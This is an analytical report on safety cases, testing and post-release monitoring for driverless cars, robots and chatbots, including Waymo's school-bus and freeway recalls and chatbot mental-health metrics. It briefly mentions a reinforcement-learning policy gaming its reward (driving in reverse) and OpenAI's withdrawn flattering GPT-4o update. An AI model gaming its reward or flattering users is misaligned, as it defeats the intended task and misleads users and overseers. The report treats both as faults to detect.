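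## Making the case for release and meeting the rules

Someone has to argue that a system's test results are good enough to release it for a particular use, given everything the tests left out. Developers of dangerous technology often write this argument down as a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

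The *claim* is what the developer wants others to accept, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. A good case also lists its *defeaters*, the doubts that would undermine the argument if justified. For a car, the claim covers only an *operational design domain*, the roads, places, weather and uses for which the developer declares the system fit.

### A short case for a merging car

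Suppose a company wants to release a car that merges using a learned policy. It claims that on dry motorway ramps at least 60 metres long, in daylight, the car will cause at most one collision per million merges. A safety filter rejects any merge that would leave too short a gap in front or behind. The company argues that the car can therefore cause a collision only if the policy proposes an unsafe merge and the filter fails to reject it.

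| Part | Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The list covers every way a merge could hurt someone | Hazard analysis and crash records from similar ramps | Nobody thought of a motorcycle riding between the lanes |
| Limit | The required gap gives each car room to stop | A proof based on assumed braking and response times | The driver behind reacts more slowly than the proof assumes |
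| Policy | It proposes an unsafe merge at most once in 1,000 merges | Simulated merges with the filter switched off | Simulated drivers make room more readily than real ones |
| Filter | It misses at most 3 unsafe merges in 10,000 | 10,000 unsafe merges, staged at random in recorded traffic, all rejected | The policy's own unsafe merges may be harder to detect |

Multiplying the last two rates gives one unsafe merge in about 3.3 million, which would meet the target even if every unsafe merge ended in a collision.

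The weakest step in the argument is the multiplication, because it assumes that the policy and the filter fail independently. The testers staged unsafe merges at random, but the policy tends to propose one when something has gone wrong, such as the sensors missing a motorcycle. If the filter uses the same sensors, it will miss the motorcycle too. If this causes just 1% of the policy's unsafe proposals, an unsafe merge will get through once in 100,000 merges, ten times the permitted rate.

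The company could test the filter on the policy's own unsafe proposals instead. To meet the target, the filter can miss at most 1 in 1,000, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 unsafe proposals without a miss. The policy makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 merges, so this would take 3 million merges. But 3 million merges without a collision would support the main claim directly, so splitting the argument in two saves testing only if the failures are independent. Giving the filter its own radar would make independence more plausible, though a lorry could still hide the motorcycle from both sensors.

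### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process and a set of argument templates for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. AMLAS suits supervised learning, where developers can inspect a fixed set of training examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to RL. They call the result AMLAS-RL and demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The method has six stages, and each adds a piece of the argument:

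1. *Scoping.* The team describes the system and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements the policy has to meet. The vehicle must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in the unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
2. *Requirements.* The team restates these in terms that engineers can train and test. A single action is hard to label safe or unsafe, so RL requirements usually apply to whole sequences of actions. The team also marks those that conflict with reaching the goal, because they may need a separate cost.
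3. *Data.* An RL system generates its own data by acting, so the team examines the simulator. It asks whether the physics is accurate, whether the inputs match those of the real machine, whether the scenes cover the conditions of use, and whether training visits the important situations often enough. Developers write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate verification team writes a test plan that the developers can't see.
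4. *Learning.* The developers choose the reward, train one or more policies, record their decisions and use the internal tests to pick the best candidate.
5. *Verification.* The separate team runs its own tests, concentrating on dangerous situations. Where possible, it also analyses a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers put the policy into the complete system and run realistic missions. They log the sequence of events before each error, which can reveal whether the policy is gaming its reward, for example by always driving in reverse.

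The trained vehicle seemed to pass the internal tests. It reached the goal in 60.2% of 1,000 missions, hit the obstacle in about 7.6%, and spent an average of 15.9 steps per mission in unsafe zones. The verification team got similar results from 500 random missions, then ran 250 missions that started within 0.3 metres of the obstacle. In these, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. The vehicle missed two of its three requirements, so Imrie and colleagues advised returning to stage 3.

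The evidence was weak even before those targeted tests. A success rate measured over 1,000 missions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a result of 60.2% can't show that the true rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the only reported figure is an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps while the average stays below 16. The published formulas for the mathematical check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The reported percentages make sense, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up, but a reviewer should catch it.

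Sending a policy back also weakens later tests. Once developers know that it failed near the obstacle, they can train for that situation, so the verification team needs new tests each round.

AMLAS-RL takes the requirements from the first stage as correct, so it does not determine whether a 10% collision rate is acceptable. A team applying it to a chatbot would probably get stuck at the second stage, because they could write a testable requirement about confirmed bookings but not about emotional dependence.

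### Who approves a Waymo release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* how the company decides whether new driving software is ready. Industry standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition that allows for some remaining risk.

Six of Waymo's twelve criteria concern driving. For one, reviewers compare the car with a model of an attentive human driver in dangerous situations that other road users create. For another, they compare its predicted collision rates, at each level of severity, with those of human drivers. The other four cover stopping or getting stranded in other people's way, obeying traffic law, behaving safely around pedestrians and cyclists, and handling situations likely to cause serious injury.

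The remaining six cover the rest of the system and the company's procedures: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks that the system meets its written requirements, severity ratings for software bugs based on their worst plausible outcome, tracking of unresolved risks, and monitoring of the cars in service. Several measure whether staff have finished a task properly, which a collision rate wouldn't show.

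Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release. It can also limit the total mileage, divide it among cities, exclude conditions such as dense fog, or introduce the software in phases. If a new fault injured one person per million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would injure about four people in the first week. A first phase of 100,000 miles would have about a 10% chance of injuring anyone.

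No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully numerical total isn't currently achievable and that no criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release before. This is reasonable when the risks are so different, but it leaves a lot to the board's judgement. The paper doesn't include the targets, so an outsider can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release. People who don't run the methods write the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they all work for Waymo.

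### The rules for cars

UL 4600, a voluntary standard, gives criteria for judging an autonomous vehicle's safety case without prescribing a design. ISO 21448, also voluntary, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads a scene in low sun. Developers who follow it have to reduce the dangerous situations they know about and search for others. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), a developer's acceptance criteria define what counts as unreasonable risk, so a company can follow the standard and still set a lenient limit.

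US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards mostly concern equipment. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA treats whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question. A learned policy has to get that timing right. The agency also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles in June. By July, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the government was working on requirements for how such cars behave.

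In the meantime, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies named in the agency's order have five days to report a driverless car crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag, a towed vehicle or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA decided against requiring reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also doesn't require them to report mileage, as its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

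California requires more before release. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must prepare a safety case. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operating weather. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Companies must also answer first responders within 30 seconds, whereas a San Francisco dispatcher previously spent 53 minutes on hold.

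Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate would still be more than 30 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence.

The EU requires approval before a fully automated car goes on sale. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the EU's 2022 regulation and an earlier UN regulation both use human driving as the baseline, but neither explains clearly how to handle concerns that accident statistics don't capture.

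In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for driverless systems. They require an audited safety management system, performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, and monitoring after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety case and virtual, track and road tests among the requirements. In a forum report on the same site, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules depend more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks. The US voted in favour, but Covington points out that the rules won't bind US companies unless NHTSA writes them into its own rules.

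### The rules for robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), it excludes service robots and consumer products, so it doesn't apply to a robot that a family buys for its kitchen.

The closest standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. By mid-2026 a revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft. According to ISO, the revision considers physical contact between people and robots. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that it sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together.

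Mint reports that the expert panel drafting ISO 25785-1, the workplace standard for robots that must balance, expects to publish it by mid-2028. The scope in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* doesn't mention learned control.

These standards still apply when a robot's policy is learned, so an industrial arm has to respect the same limits on separation and force. But unlike AMLAS-RL, none of them guides a team through choosing a reward or simulator.

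From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation is due to require an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". These could include a learned filter that stops a robot near a person. It is less clear whether the rule covers a filter that no longer learns once it is sold, or a learned policy that performs no safety function.

### The rules for chatbots

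California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and exempts those that only handle customer service. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish a procedure for responding to suicidal messages that includes a referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users known to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

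That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise with better detection or with more users in distress. The reminder addresses prolonged use, but a teenager can dismiss it in a second.

A New York law in force since November 2025 also requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Neither law requires the company to alert a user's family, which Mathias Habib's parents allege it failed to do. Draft rules that China published in December 2025 would require a person to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user announced a plan to commit suicide.

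The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A model that encourages one person to stop taking her medicine might count as an incident, but the Act's definition of large-scale risk fits a cyberattack better than users' gradually growing dependence on a model.

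### Before sale, after sale and stopping a product

| Product and place | Approval before sale | Reporting duties | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, US federal | No; makers certify their own vehicles | Serious crashes within five days, others monthly | Regulator can force a recall for a safety defect |
| Driverless cars, California | Yes; permits, test miles and a safety case | Collisions, miles driven, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking | State can restrict a fleet or suspend its permit |
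| Driverless cars, EU | Yes; an authority approves the vehicle type | Safety performance in service | Authorities can withdraw approval |
| Home robots, US | No | Defects that could create a substantial hazard | Regulator can seek a recall |
| Home robots, EU | Usually the maker's own declaration | Serious accidents | Authorities can order withdrawal or recall |
| Companion chatbots, California | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | An injured user can ask a court for an order |
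| Most capable AI models, EU | No, but developers must notify the Commission | Serious incidents | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Only the car rules in California and the EU routinely require official approval before a system reaches the public. Legislators there could build on a century of car registration and inspection. Chatbots don't routinely need such approval, even though a company can release a new one to hundreds of millions of people in a day.

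### Who checks the company's argument

The main criticism of safety cases is that developers both write them and judge whether they are good enough. In the US, the dispute centres on the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), makers would certify that they had completed a safety case and show it to the regulator on request, but wouldn't need approval.

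The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objects that the bill would put 80,000-pound lorries on the road on the basis of "unverified assertions", as Land Line's *Don't take the driverless trucking company's word for it, OOIDA says* (2026) reports. Its members could lose work to driverless lorries, but its point is accurate, because nobody outside the company has to read a safety case unless someone asks for it.

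There are good reasons for the developer to write the case, but they don't explain why it should also have the final say. The developer knows the system best, and a regulator with few specialists might approve a bad case and make it seem more trustworthy than it is. Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions. Without the table for the merging car, the company might never have noticed that it was assuming independent failures. A written case gives investigators and courts something to compare with what happened.

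UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can be a company employee. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and that each claim leads back to evidence, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by one of the standard's main contributors. Such an audit would find a missing test in the merging case, but it could easily pass the faulty multiplication, because evidence supports both rates. Later editions of the standard gave the assessor a more substantial role. A company can keep the case private and release only a report on how far it conforms to the standard.

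An assessor who could run new tests would be more useful. The verification team in AMLAS-RL found the delivery vehicle's weakness by starting it close to the obstacle, a condition the developers' own tests hadn't singled out. A regulator could choose such a team and charge the developer for it, so the team wouldn't rely on the developer for its next contract. The team wouldn't necessarily need access to the software, since Liu and colleagues designed their driving examination for outsiders. It would need to test the exact version the company plans to release, early enough for a bad result to affect the release.

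The same approach would work less well for chatbots. An assessor could have its own simulated users talk to a chatbot for weeks, but somebody would still have to decide which replies were harmful. The clinicians who reviewed GPT-5's replies for OpenAI disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. The assessor could at least publish the disputed replies with the reasons on each side, so that the company wasn't the only one deciding what to accept.

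## Watching the system in service and judging whether a repair worked

A safety case predicts how a system will behave, and a company learns only after release whether the prediction was right. For driverless cars, much of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash counts alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

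By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, whoever was at fault, was 0.01 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo describes this as 95% fewer crashes, or 55 fewer, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had 3. The city figures imply that two of these 3 happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

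With three crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Even if the reduction were only 85%, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

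Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because the human rate is 0.39 in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes but less than a third of the miles. Even if the benchmark were twice the correct figure, Waymo's cars would have had about 93% fewer serious crashes than expected under the corrected benchmark.

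NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for this when it counts crashes that cause injuries of any severity, and its cars had 82% fewer of these than the benchmark. Without the adjustment, the figure would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust its benchmark for serious injuries, so that benchmark may be too low, which would understate the cars' advantage.

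Other choices favour Waymo. A crash counts against human drivers if the police record a serious injury, but it counts against Waymo only if the company reports an alleged serious injury or death to NHTSA and the police report confirms it. Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

The total also combines every software version since the service began. If the newest version had driven 10 million miles and was only as safe as a human driver, it would have had about two serious crashes. Adding those to the three would still leave a 91% reduction, so the headline figure could hide a bad update for some time.

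Waymo's safety record is weakest on rear-end collisions. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones, which make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. Needless braking would add to these crashes, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the totals don't show how many it caused.

Analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). These may not be two separate checks, because the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes the newsletter and Ars Technica has republished his articles. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling,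 although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Companies file the reports that make up the federal data, so outsiders can check Waymo's arithmetic much more easily than they can check whether a report is missing.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Crash and injury counts leave out cases where a car breaks a safety rule without hitting anyone. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, though nobody was hurt. In one case in Austin, a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by NPR.

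Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to clear the path. Waymo sent a correction to all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 of them.

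The August release may not explain every case. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta "since May". The release can't have caused any that happened before it.

More cases followed the correction. Austin's school district had counted 20 by 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) and at least 24 by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*, 2026). At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from the remote assistant.

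In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair doesn't prove that the repair failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and the later count covers a much longer period. If NHTSA had counted 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 22 in the next 22 weeks of school, the rate would have halved, from two a week to one. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says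 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo's reply has similar limits. Citations undercount incidents, since the case Waymo lists as the first didn't lead to a citation, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Still, many school weeks without a citation are better evidence than Waymo had when it announced the repair.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

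Waymo's cars began using freeways in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes 13 cases in which its cars entered road works. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs they hadn't recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the road works, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

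Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 cars. The new software recognised road works better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in a work zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and the cars returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

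The problem came back between 1 October and 9 November, when 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo tightened its operating limits to keep cars away from closures.

On 11 November California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department acted because three cars had entered an active closure on 5 November and another had tried the next day to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the recent road-works incidents in California had involved no collisions or injuries, and it paused its freeway service in other states too.

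On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision in which a police officer directing a Waymo was briefly hidden from its view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

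Waymo's crash record is a weak argument against the ban, because the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The absence of collisions is also little reassurance to road workers, who depend on traffic staying on the other side of the cones.

### From a fault to a working repair

The recalls suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. *Detect the fault.* A company's own monitoring can miss things. Waymo's records picked up the September bus case, but NHTSA opened its first investigation because of a media report, and the school district in Austin collected its own footage.
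2. *Restrict the system.* The company keeps it out of the situation it handles badly. Waymo did this on freeways in May. It refused when Austin's school district asked it to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses.
3. *Repair the cause.* In both recalls, a car could give the wrong one of two sensible rules priority. Correcting a single location or type of sign would have left that conflict in place.
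4. *Test for side effects.* The school-bus fault was itself a side effect of an update to the prediction software. A car that now always waits for a school bus might block an ambulance behind it. One that never enters a coned-off lane might give up its only escape from a crash.
5. *Show that the repair works.* The company counts encounters in which the repaired system behaves correctly, starting with safety drivers or a small fleet, before it lifts the restriction.

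Restricting a service also creates risk, because some passengers will switch to cars with human drivers. Suppose Waymo's Austin cars drove 20,000 miles a week during the school-bus hours. At Austin's human benchmark of 0.17 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers covering all of those miles would have about 0.0034 serious crashes a week, or one in nearly six years. Austin had been recording roughly 1.5 bus violations a week. The pause would therefore have been safer if more than about 1 violation in 440 would have seriously injured a child. Nobody knows that probability, but the calculation suggests that Waymo's good average record wasn't enough reason to refuse to pause.

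### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a faulty car illegally passes 1 in every 1,000 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, engineers need 3,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that a repair has reduced the rate at all. Showing a tenfold reduction takes 30,000 encounters without a violation, or about 47,000 if one violation occurs.

At that failure rate, Austin's first 20 violations would correspond to about 20,000 encounters over roughly 75 school days, or 270 a day. At that pace, the cars could complete 3,000 encounters without a violation in 11 school days, but 30,000 would take 22 school weeks.

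The real counts from Austin were too small to show quickly whether the repair had worked. The district recorded about 19 violations in the 13 school weeks before the repair and 5 in the next six, so the weekly rate fell by about 43%. If the repair had done nothing and the number of encounters per week had stayed the same, chance would produce a drop at least that large nearly one time in five.

Road works are harder to count because several cars can make the same mistake at one site. The seven cars that entered road works on 18 May were not seven independent failures, and 500 cars that pass the same closure correctly are closer to one success than to 500. If the old software mishandled 1 closure in 200, engineers would need 600 different closures without an incursion to show any improvement, and 6,000 to show a tenfold improvement. In a region with 20 new closures a night, that would take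 30 and 300 nights.

Before California lifts its ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways, it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to road works and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Requiring tests at a set number of different road closures would make that condition easier to check. Waymo plans to continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, who can keep the cars out of construction zones while the company collects the data. The tests should record what the car would have done without the specialist, because otherwise a timely takeover will look like a success for the car.

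### Updates or continual learning

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses for weeks after the company had found the fault. A system that kept learning in service, which is called *continual learning*, might have corrected itself sooner. This approach appeals most where conditions keep changing, such as when a robot's joints wear out, roads get new layouts or people find new uses for a chatbot.

But if showing a tenfold improvement takes 22 school weeks, no version of a policy that changes every night will run long enough to show one. Small changes also compound. If the test for each nightly update allows the violation rate to rise by up to 1% over the previous night's, the rate could be nearly 38 times as high after a year, even though every update passed. The test should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline.

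A network can also lose old skills while it learns new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, discourages this by training on

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θ is the network's numerical settings, θ* is their values before the new training, and L_new is the error on the new task. Fᵢ measures how much the old skills depend on setting i, and λ sets how strongly training protects those skills. This protection has a safety weakness because Fᵢ is an average over the old data. If very few of the old examples include stopped school buses, the settings that matter for them may get little protection. Designers can instead replay such rare cases during every update and reject any version that fails one.

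Safe continual RL adds a limit on harm to this process, so that the policy has to adapt without exceeding the limit under either the old conditions or the new ones. The software first has to notice that conditions have changed. One simple detector keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Suppose a home robot lets a cup slip in 2% of handovers when its gripper is new and in 10% when it is worn. A monitor keeps a running total, adding 0.95 for each slip and subtracting 0.05 for each handover without one, but never going below zero. While the gripper is new, the total keeps falling back towards zero. Once the gripper wears out, the total rises by an average of 0.05 per handover, so it reaches an alarm level of 3 after about 60 handovers. The robot could then go back to a slower, well-tested grip while it learns a new one.

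This works for gradual wear and for harms mild enough that they can be allowed to happen and counted. It doesn't suit a sudden change, such as a lane that closed an hour ago, because the first mistake may be serious. Any guarantee also depends on assumptions about how fast conditions change. For cars and robots around the public, it is currently more defensible to let a copy of the policy learn in the background without controlling anything, and to release it only after it passes the same tests as any other update. A fixed safety filter can stay in place throughout.

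### Robots, where few people are counting

Monitoring home robots is harder because the public record is mostly videos and news reports. US employers must tell the workplace safety regulator within 24 hours if an employee is hospitalized or loses a finger, but families don't have to report such injuries.

A lack of injury reports is weak evidence of safety when most injuries go unreported. Suppose families report one injury in ten. If a maker receives no reports in a year, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 30 people were hurt. With 10,000 robots that each work two hours a day, that is up to about four injuries per million operating hours.

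Robot makers could collect much better data, because a robot can record its own falls, emergency stops, remote takeovers and contacts above the force limit. If they published these counts with operating hours, outsiders could compare one software version with the next without seeing video from inside anyone's home. The counts would still miss harm that no sensor measures, such as emotional dependence.

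### What chatbot companies can count

A chatbot company can search its own conversations for signs of trouble. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, though some may have been in more than one group.

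These figures include everyone the system detected in distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good help. The percentages also depend on the detector's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms, and the figure leaves out anyone it missed. Companies measure different things, too. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were about emotional needs, such as advice on relationships, counselling or companionship. That is a share of conversations rather than users, and it includes far milder cases, so it can't be used to judge which chatbot is safer.

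OpenAI also published results for a repair to GPT-5. On difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that unwanted replies in recent real conversations about mental health had fallen by 65% to 80%. This estimate is closer to the evidence a carmaker needs, because it doesn't rely on invented users. But OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, built the detector and calculated the result itself.

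A repair is easier to check in a chatbot than in a car in one respect, because the company can randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the replies. If the repair halved the share of bad replies from 2% to 1%, about 2,300 relevant conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect the improvement. But clinicians would have to judge all of these conversations, and the company would leave some distressed users with a version it believes is worse. If the old version is clearly dangerous, the company should withdraw it immediately, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update, and compare the new version with saved conversations instead.

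Better replies may still not help users. A conversation record ends when the user stops typing, so it won't show whether she later called her doctor or stopped taking her medicine. To find out, researchers would have to ask volunteers weeks later. Ideally, they would also have access to medical records, and the company would not decide what they publish.
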